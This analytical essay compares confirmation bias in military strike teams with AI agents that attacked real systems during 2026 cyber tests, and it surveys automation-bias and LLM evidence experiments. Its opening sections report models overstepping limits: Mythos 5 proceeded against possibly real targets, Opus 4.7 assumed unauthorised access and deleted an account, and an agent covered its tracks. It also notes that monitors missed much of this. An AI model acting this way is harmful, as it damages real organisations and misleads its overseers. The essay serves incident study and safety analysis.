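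The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, and the researchers had asked them directly whether the output was real. But the assurance cannot explain why the model became less willing to acknowledge possible harm during the run. When researchers paused the replay shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

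### Whether the stated belief caused the attack

Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to attack, which suggests that it did not attack only because it thought the internet was simulated. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed itself to the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the added evidence. In one replay, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" although the repository looked real, or like a very complete simulation.

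The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told unmistakably that the system was on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Its belief therefore had some influence, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

After losing its target, the internal research model examined more closely whether the internet was real, using a long stretch of reasoning and several experiments. Some of the evidence was mixed because certain replies came back implausibly fast. The model counted 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real network, while a fresh copy counted 66 per cent. The research model concluded that the network was a sealed replica, attacked a neighbouring system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

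In July Anthropic treated that stop as a hopeful sign, because this was the newest of the three models. The September replays made it look more like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions of the same point only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped when researchers inserted into its reasoning a flat statement that the target was real, and never stopped when they made the company look fictitious. For this model, the mistaken belief does seem to have mattered a great deal.

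Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it wrongly concluded that it had permission to target the site. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network, and the model treated this as proof that the company was part of the exercise. Like the gunship crew at Kunduz, it began searching because its intended target was out of reach, and it accepted a loose match.

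In Anthropic's replays with the original evidence, Opus 4.7 took some action against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only involved reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model usually answered yes when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

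### From operational failure to misalignment

In its first disclosure, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, their tendency to act as their developers intend. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The company withdrew much of this in its September report, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

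Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue, and they were reckless, willing to keep working even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5 and least concerned about the early version of Opus 4.6, which had tried to abandon the exercise when its target became unreachable. A fault in the test software blocked its command to quit, and it tried seven more times.

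The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by any of the models to conceal their actions. This is weaker evidence that their explanations were candid. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Its explanations could also mislead a reader even if it did not intend to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when the reasoning was removed. A military lawyer in a strike cell could be misled in a similar way if he judges a target from the cell's own account of the facts.

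The finding also does not extend to a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten test runs in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a false statement about the network did not cause these actions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

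Other developers' test environments also failed to contain their models. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed intrusions during tests, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) put the number of companies at three. Only the models' transcripts could show whether they also mistook the real networks for a simulation.

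Anthropic paused its cyber tests and changed how it runs them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, a check before each test that the environment is sealed, and confirmation that the exercise can be solved. Prompts must now give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

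The company also found a probable mistake in training. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the test cannot show how they would behave on a real network.

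Much of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, and other AI models graded many of the replays. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and staff for its own investigation. As of early December 2026, there is no known report of METR's findings.

### How far the comparison with strike teams holds

The Kabul strike cell and Mythos 5 both interpreted later evidence through an early premise, then took consequential action. The cell took a laptop bag for a bomber's bag after the stop at the suspected compound, and Mythos 5 took a security scanner for an actor after the prompt's assurance. But the Kabul cell mostly saw ambiguous things, which should have left its confidence unchanged, while Mythos 5 saw a great deal of evidence directly against its premise. The air controller at Uruzgan is a closer match to Mythos 5, because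 he watched a convoy drive away from his troops and decided that it must be flanking them.

The models also had a better excuse than a strike team for starting with a false belief. Their operators had told them something false about the test, and a model has good reason to trust its operators about that. A strike team also gets its first tip from someone else, but its job includes checking the tip, and it can usually ask its headquarters for help. The early version of Opus 4.6 had nobody to ask and no working way to stop. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The excuse is weaker for what the models did later in a run.

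The harms differed in kind. The Kabul missile killed ten people. The intrusions exposed credentials, which a company can replace, and personal records, which it cannot recall once leaked. Opus 4.7 also deleted a user's account.

The causes are harder to compare. The inquiries into the Kabul and Kunduz strikes concluded that the people involved had sincerely mistaken their targets, and nothing public suggests that they would have fired if they had known the truth. The internal research model fits that pattern fairly well, but Mythos 5 fits it badly because it often went ahead after writing that the target might be real. It may have claimed that everything was simulated partly to justify a course it had already chosen. Results from Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity weakly support this. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools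 picked up a signal that the surroundings were real, but such tools can produce false readings.

The law of war favours restraint when there is doubt about a target, but Mythos 5 often dismissed its doubts and continued. In one replay it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. A researcher then pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model called its 5 per cent a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent. In 56 per cent of the replays where it had admitted some possibility of harm and was asked a similar question, it fell back on certainty that the target was not real. It stopped or scaled back in 7 per cent.

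## Experiments on how people and language models judge accumulating evidence

An experimenter can give two groups the same evidence, change one thing, such as the order of the facts, and see whether their answers differ. Investigators of the Kabul strike cannot make this comparison because they cannot rerun the day with a different first tip.

### First guesses from poor evidence

Bruner and Potter (1964), in *Interference in Visual Recognition*, showed people photographs of ordinary objects that came slowly into focus. People who began with a badly blurred picture took longer to recognise the object than people who began with a clearer one. Looking at the blur for longer also slowed recognition. Bruner and Potter thought that people formed wrong guesses from the blur and then found them hard to give up.

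People can also go wrong with clear evidence if they choose it badly. *CogBias* (2026) credits Peter Wason with first documenting confirmation bias in hypothesis testing, in an experiment published in 1960. Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was that the numbers increase. A student who suspected "numbers rising by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. Only six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. The answers were true, but many other rules would have produced the same answers, so their likelihood ratio was close to one.

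Wason's students chose uninformative tests, whereas the Kabul strike cell mostly misread ambiguous things it happened to see. *CogBias* notes that psychologists treat these as different forms of confirmation bias, so a method that reduces one may not help with the other.

### People advised by a machine

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

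| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They did not know that the agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. Trusting a competent adviser would have been sensible after such a brief look, but they had no evidence that the robot was competent. It had told them it could be wrong, and nobody told them how often it had been right. In the online experiment, they still rated it as better at the task than themselves.

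*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

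In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

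Military education may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers at a selective academy, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They also scored 77 per cent during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the analysis adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate the distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in 44 per cent of rounds, so there should have been about 520 trials with AI advice in total. The analysis covers 516. A cadet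 who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, provides clearer evidence of distrust. Several participants refused to credit a machine's moral reasoning even when it matched their own, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may distrust a machine's ethics and still accept its label for an aircraft.

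Radiologists are among the most highly trained image analysts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were right 82 per cent of the time with a correct suggestion and 46 per cent with a wrong one. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still misled experts on many scans.

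Machine advice can also make trained people more accurate overall. In a Swedish screening trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 5.1 when two radiologists read each scan without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. An aid that is usually right can prevent more errors than it causes, even when automation bias leads people to accept some of its mistakes.

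### Where a model starts its search

Language models increasingly gather their own evidence before they answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events, with a small collection of documents to search. The models could see short extracts in the search results but had to spend part of a fixed budget to open a document. Xiao and Yu then changed the starting conditions in three ways:

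- The first page of results listed a document supporting a wrong answer either above or below one supporting the right answer.
- The model started with a record of ten earlier search steps, which had either followed a dead end or covered unrelated material.
- The user either suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, or suggested nothing.

The table gives the harm from each change in percentage points.

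| Model | More wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Fewer changes of strategy after a dead end | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | None detected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The order of the documents mattered because the models had to choose what to read. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but did so in 43 per cent of the 142 trials where it did not. MiniMax, by contrast, chose the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time even after opening the right document. The two documents directly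 contradicted each other, so declining to choose was often reasonable, and several models did so in most trials.

The dead-end record had about the same effect whether the prompt described the work as the model's own or as a previous assistant's. An agent that takes over another's notes can therefore continue that agent's mistake, as the day shift in a command post might.

GPT-5.6 Sol lost accuracy after a wrong suggestion mainly because it found less of the evidence against that suggestion. In the 66 trials where it opened such evidence, it never followed the suggestion. Part of the cause may be mechanical, because a keyword search that includes the suggested name will favour documents containing that name. An analyst who searches a database for a suspect's name has the same problem. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also studies confirmation bias in how models choose their evidence, whereas earlier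 work mostly tested how they judge arguments they were given.

Early information can also outweigh later information in medical consultations. *CLIMB* (2026) tested cases in which a patient had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other, even though it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

### Committing before the evidence is in

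In medical diagnosis, as in targeting, facts arrive in pieces and someone must decide when there are enough. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. After every observation, a model had to wait or make a final choice among ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed on that point.

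All nine models in the main test, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, often answered at the wrong time. The smallest answered too early in 99 per cent of cases. Letting models reason at length before each decision made the problem worse. Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 94 per cent of cases, up from 37 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 37 per cent. This may be because reasoning after every observation gives a model more chances to settle on an answer too soon, but Feng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

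They also shuffled the observations that came before the marked point. This changed the outcome in 29 to 53 per cent of cases. But when a model waited until the marked point under both orders, the probabilities it gave to the ten diagnoses were nearly the same in each. The order therefore seems to have affected when a model acted more than the probabilities it eventually gave.

In cases where a model had answered too early, forcing it to wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points. But Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested separately, often waited too long. It answered early in only 11 per cent of cases but never answered in 60 per cent, even after seeing all the evidence. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a similar trade-off in psychiatry, where permission to abstain delayed premature diagnoses but left some patients without a diagnosis.

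An early answer does less damage if the model can change it. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,035 cases, told them to wait for enough information, and let them revise their answers. More than half of the first answers came within the first two turns. Later evidence mostly improved these answers, and in some models changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as the reverse. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were 76.5 per cent correct and its final answers 94.8 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent it scored when it saw the whole case at once. A missile strike, however, resembles the design in which the first answer is final.

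Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still chose a wrong option in 55 to 81 per cent of cases. The multiple-choice format may inflate these rates, because it implies that one of the options is right. The gunship crew at Kunduz had a similar problem when they looked for the best match around a field that did not contain their target.

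### More turns and more confidence

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models perform tasks they receive piece by piece. They split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into short messages. Fifteen models scored on average 39 per cent lower on the split tasks than when they received each task in full at once. When the same pieces were put into one message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a solution too soon and then build on their own mistakes. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than with the full task, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

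Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests on different tasks found smaller losses. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) let ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, look up documents as they answered. The models' scores fell by an average of 11.7 per cent when the question arrived in pieces and each search used everything the user had said so far. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 per cent on opening requests to 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups, but the AI judge had no access to evidence from earlier requests and may have marked some good answers as unsupported.

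In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models guessing a hidden object or city were about as accurate when the clues were spread over several turns as when one message summarized them. Models may recover more easily from a wrong guess in such games than from a false assumption on which they have built a long program.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether confidence rises with information or merely with the number of turns. They added either a real clue or an exchange with no content, such as a question about whether the hint was valid. In the city game, the probability that Llama 3.1-8B gave to its answer being true rose from 74 to 83 per cent after a real clue and to 85 per cent after an empty exchange, so the longer conversation was enough to make the model more confident.

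This did not happen with every model or every measure. When the researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1-70B whether the clues were enough to identify one answer, its probability fell from 14 to 3 per cent after the empty exchange. Asking "Do we have enough to exclude the alternatives?" may therefore give a better signal than asking "Are we right?" All four models in the study came from older families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so newer models may behave differently.

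Repeated reports from one source can also raise confidence too far. A standard formula in statistics gives the value of $k$ reports whose errors are normally distributed, equally large on average and correlated by $\rho$. Together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. If the correlation is 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further reports can bring the total to more than two. If screeners interpret everything through the same tip, more hours of video may add very little.

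*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models make this correction. Two sources each gave three reports, every report had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the prompt stated how closely reports from the same source were linked. The researchers could calculate the exact probability and compare it with each model's answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did very well when the reports were independent. Telling them to count only the first report from each source made both models discard good evidence, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule perfectly would add almost exactly that much error, so their answers without it must have been nearly perfect.

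Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the reports from each source were just copies. The same instruction reduced its mean squared error by 0.030, so its root-mean-square error without the instruction must have been at least 17 percentage points, which is what double counting would produce. Even the stronger models had the help of a prompt that told them how far the reports depended on each other, which analysts rarely know.

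*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted false reports more often when the reports matched a mistake the model was already likely to make than when they contained different but equally frequent errors. Tests that use arbitrary wrong answers can therefore make a model look more resistant to false reports than it is.

### From the laboratory to crews and agents

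The people in these experiments worked alone on brief tasks, usually with one piece of advice, whereas members of a strike team watch for hours, see different things and pass their interpretations to one another. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained personnel. Their figures of 58 and 67 per cent are therefore poor estimates of how often a drone crew would defer to a machine. The experiments are better evidence that people defer most when they are unsure, since participants who reversed their answers had started about 17 points less confident than those who kept them.

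The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was random, so it was wrong far more often than an armed force would tolerate in a working system. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in real use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better detector could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave its users less likely to catch each one.

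Results for language models carry over more directly in one respect, because a developer can deploy the same model that researchers tested. But Xiao and Yu's documents were typically 17 or 18 words long and their agents had at most 12 tool calls, while Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its 2026 run on the real internet. The models also differ too much to generalize from one to another. A user's wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on Opus 5 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 42 points. The newest models in these studies, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, took only the double-counting test, which required no searching.

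Developers can narrow this gap by replaying recorded runs with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after its incidents. An armed force could run a similar test on people by showing old surveillance video to new screeners and giving only half of them the original tip.

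## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The observers in these cases watched for periods ranging from one minute to many hours. Each started from a false premise that a person or record in the chain could have contradicted.

| Case | Time watched | First false premise | Evidence against it | Failed handoff | Role of software | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 7 minutes | The aircraft is an F-14 | A steady climb inside an air corridor | Correct altitude, from console to captain | Tracked the aircraft correctly | Minutes to decide, during a gun battle |
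| RAF Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The aircraft is a missile | It was on the published return route | Friendly codes and air picture, to the battery | Made the false classification | About 1 minute to decide |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Almost 4 hours | The convoy is a Taliban force | Children, and a course away from the troops | Screeners' doubts, to the ground commander | None known | Commander expected an attack |
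| Kunduz, 2015 | Part of one night | The building that fits the description is the target | Coordinates that pointed elsewhere | No-strike list, to the crew | Aiming error at long range, failed data link | Headquarters thought troops were in danger |
| Kabul, 2021 | 8 hours | The first stop ties the car to ISIS-K | Hours at an aid office | The office's identity and the CIA's warning, to the strike cell | None known | Commanders expected another bombing |
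| Gaza convoy, 2024 | At least half an hour | The gunmen are Hamas and are in the charity's cars | Gunmen got out of a different car | Approved route, to the brigade | None in the official findings | The cars were moving |
| Minab, 2026 | No known recent check | The building belongs to a naval base | A dividing wall, a website, a note from 2019 | The analyst's note, to the target database | Sped up approval | Over 1,000 targets in a day, but months to check them |
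| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Nearly 1,900 actions | The machines have no internet access | Real websites and companies | News of the open connection, to the model | Made the judgement and acted on it | None known |

### Where each error began

The Minab school was mislabeled before anyone planned the strike, so the planners could target it by mistake without misreading any images. Almost any recent look at the building would have helped. The Tornado's crew died because a computer misclassified their aircraft and the Patriot crew had little besides the computer's classification to go on. Another minute of tracking would probably have helped there too.

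In Kabul and Uruzgan, the people watching saw a bag, some containers and men at prayer, and described them more or less correctly but misjudged what they meant. More video gave them more to misinterpret, so watching for longer protected much less against misidentification than it would have at Minab or in Kuwait.

The Kunduz crew had correct coordinates but chose the wrong building from a description. An F-14 pilot had made the same mistake in Iraq on 6 April 2003, according to *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a study for the Pentagon (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). An air controller who could see only three arms of a crossroads told the pilot that the enemy was at a T-intersection. The pilot found a real T-intersection with troops at it and attacked. The troops were US special forces and their Kurdish allies, and the strike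 killed 19 Kurdish fighters and civilians. The Americans had been transmitting their position, but nobody had passed it on to the network that combat aircraft used.

That case was mainly friendly fire and involved no long surveillance, but it had the same broken handoff as most rows of the table. After examining more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm, Lewis and colleagues concluded that such incidents usually come from several failures at once, and that somebody often knew a detail that would have stopped the attack. They cite Kabul, where the US Agency for International Development knew the locations Ahmadi's charity used because it funded the work there, but that knowledge was not in the intelligence channels that informed the strike.

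### Ten signs, or one sign ten times

If 1,000 cars in a city fit a warning and one of them carries a bomb, the odds that a particular car is the one with the bomb are 1 to 999 before anyone has watched it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent observation.

Give every observation a likelihood ratio of 2, so that a bomber is twice as likely as an innocent driver to do what the team sees. After ten of them the odds are

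$$\frac{1}{999} \times 2^{10} = \frac{1{,}024}{999} \approx 1.03$$

which is a probability of about 51 per cent. After fifteen, the odds are about 33 to 1, or 97 per cent. Weak signs can therefore add up to a strong case, and General McKenzie's appeal to the "cumulative force" of the evidence in Kabul would have been sound reasoning if the signs had been independent.

All ten signs might instead depend on one interpretation, such as the belief that the house where the car first stopped belongs to the enemy. Without that belief, none of the later signs would distinguish a bomber from a man at work. If the interpretation doubles the odds, they become 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If the ten signs came from three independent sources that each doubled the odds, the probability would still be only 0.8 per cent. The team's log would contain the same ten suspicious entries however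 many independent sources they came from.

A team also cannot be much surer of the car than it is of a premise on which the whole case depends. If it is 70 per cent sure about the house, it can be at most about 70 per cent sure about the car, however many bags and containers it counts afterwards. To be surer, it has to learn more about the house or find evidence against the driver that is unrelated to the house.

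The starting odds matter as much as the signs. A team that forgot about the other 999 cars and began at even odds would be 67 per cent sure after one observation and 99.9 per cent sure after ten independent ones. But the right starting odds vary by case and are not always 1 to 999. If an informant who is right half the time names a licence plate, the odds are even before surveillance begins. The three vehicles at Uruzgan, driving at night towards a place where the Taliban were gathering, also deserved more initial suspicion than a white Corolla in Kabul. Nobody knows how much more, because no one had counted the innocent convoys on those roads.

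### When people misread the signs themselves

So far the imagined team has interpreted each sign correctly and only counted it too often. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models an observer who misreads some of the signs. She starts with two equally likely hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta$. When a signal conflicts with the hypothesis she currently favours, she misreads it as support with probability $q$. She does not know she is doing this, and otherwise she reasons perfectly.

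Take signals that are 60 per cent accurate and an observer who misreads half of those that conflict with her view. If she wrongly leans towards "threat", 40 per cent of the signals will support her anyway. The other 60 per cent conflict with her view, and she turns half of them into support. She therefore perceives support with probability

$$(1-\theta) + q\theta = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

As long as she keeps leaning that way, she will on average read 20 more signals as 14 for the threat and six against. A 60 per cent signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so eight more signals for than against multiply her odds by $1.5^8$, or about 26. Someone who read the same 20 signals correctly would on average count eight for and 12 against, which would lower the odds of a threat by a factor of about five.

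Watching strengthens a wrong belief whenever the observer perceives support more than half the time:

$$(1-\theta) + q\theta > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

With $\theta = 0.6$, the threshold is one sixth. An observer who misreads less than that will always eventually abandon the wrong hypothesis, but one who misreads more may never do so, even with unlimited evidence.

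The threshold depends heavily on signal quality. The last column below applies Rabin and Schrag's formula to an observer who starts undecided and misreads half of conflicting signals.

| Signals that point the right way | Conflicting signals she must misread for an error to grow | Chance that she ends up certain of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | More than 2% | 48% |
| 60% | More than 17% | 34% |
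| 75% | More than 33% | 13% |
| 90% | More than 44% | 2% |

The weaker the evidence, the less bias it takes to lock in a mistake, from a severe bias when the evidence is clear to almost any bias when it is very weak. Silent video of small figures filmed from miles away is often very weak evidence of the people's intentions.

The 60 per cent row also shows that more evidence can raise confidence much more than accuracy. After one signal, the observer is 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. If she watches forever, she becomes completely certain but is right only 66 per cent of the time. An unbiased observer would be right about 98 per cent of the time after 101 signals.

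If the observer begins 60 per cent sure of the wrong hypothesis, the equivalent of one misleading signal, her chance of ending up certain of it rises from 34 to 72 per cent.

Rabin and Schrag also asked what an outsider should conclude from a biased observer's report. In one example, signals are 75 per cent accurate and the observer misreads 95 per cent of those that conflict with her belief. She reports four signs for a threat and three against, and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 in favour. An outsider who knows about her bias should put them at 0.63 to 1, which makes a threat less likely than not, because she would have noticed supporting signs whether or not they were real but noticed the contrary ones despite her bias. That exact situation is rare, but when signals are 60 per cent accurate and she misreads half of the conflicting ones, an outsider should still favour the opposite hypothesis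 about 27 per cent of the time after 50 signals. By the same logic, when a Predator crew that was looking for fighters reported seeing children, those reports deserved extra weight.

### How well the model fits the cases

The observer does not know that she is biased, which matches the sincere mistakes in Kabul and Kunduz better than it matches Mythos 5.

Rabin and Schrag keep $q$ constant for simplicity. They think it would be reasonable for misreading to increase as people become surer, but they do not expect a rising $q$ to change their main results. Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge possible harm as its run went on, which is consistent with misreading increasing with confidence.

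The assumption of even starting odds fits the Kabul case badly. With a base rate of one in a thousand, the observer would start out thinking the driver very probably innocent, and her bias would protect him. It could work against him only after something else had moved her past even odds. One possibility is the tendency to give prior probabilities too little weight, which *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models separately. But in that model, the beliefs of a person with this tendency follow the most recent signals, so a team with only that bias would have kept changing its mind as Ahmadi dropped off his colleagues. Explaining the Kabul case may therefore require both biases, one to start the suspicion and the other to keep it going. This is a conjecture, because nobody has published what probabilities the strike cell had in mind at any point in the day.

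None of the long surveillance cases had independent signals. The same few people watched through the same cameras and chose where to point them. In the model, observers don't choose which signals they receive. At Uruzgan, for example, the crew followed the pickup with men in the back and saw little of the vehicles that carried women and children.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, every signal favours one side, but a laptop bag does not. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes a process that fits Kabul better. A person interprets an ambiguous signal using her current belief, then counts that interpretation as new evidence for the belief. Rabin and Schrag's model is closer to the petty officer on the Vincennes, who reported a descent when his panel showed a climb, and to the air controller at Uruzgan, who took a departure for a flanking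 move.

Fryer and colleagues found that this double use of a belief is approximately optimal for someone who must interpret ambiguous signals and cares mostly about the near future. A crew with one minute left may do well to settle on an interpretation and act. That defence is weaker over eight hours, when there is time to re-examine a bag that looked sinister at nine in the morning.

Neither model explains much about the Tornado or Minab cases. The Patriot crew acted on a single classification, and no one has reported a series of observations at Minab that planners could have misread.

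### The same pattern in declassified assessments

A few famous disasters might be exceptions, so a broader source is useful. The New York Times used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Airwars (2023) published a selection of these assessments that its researchers chose because they resembled the Kabul strike, so the selection illustrates the pattern but can't be used to estimate how common it was.

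On 7 December 2016, coalition forces watched a building near Raqqa in Syria for six hours. They concluded that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, and bombed the building, killing at least seven civilians. The assessment found that they had been wrong about both the weapons and the vests. The coalition's public statement, preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, said that a strike on a compound "occupied by ISIL fighters" had unintentionally killed seven civilians, but did not mention a misidentification. The investigation held that the coalition had taken all feasible precautions, and the case came to light only because of a report on social media.

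In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, a strike team saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into what it believed was an ISIS fighting position. The object was a child, who died in the strike. The team had 17 minutes of grainy footage, according to a newspaper investigation by Azmat Khan, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Analysts who later reviewed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition screen recognised a small person. The poor picture left the shape open to interpretation, and the team's belief about the building made equipment seem more likely than a child. The reviewers were looking into a report of civilian deaths, so it is impossible to say how much a better screen alone would have helped.

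The longest surveillance in these accounts may have been at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet where American bombs killed more than 120 villagers in July 2016, by the newspaper's count. The task force believed it had seen fighters gathering at three staging areas. Survivors said that drones had flown overhead for weeks while about 200 people walked to the same four houses every night for shelter. The drones had reassured them because they assumed the coalition could see who they were. The military's investigation acknowledged between seven and 24 civilian deaths and maintained that the civilians had been mixed in with fighters.

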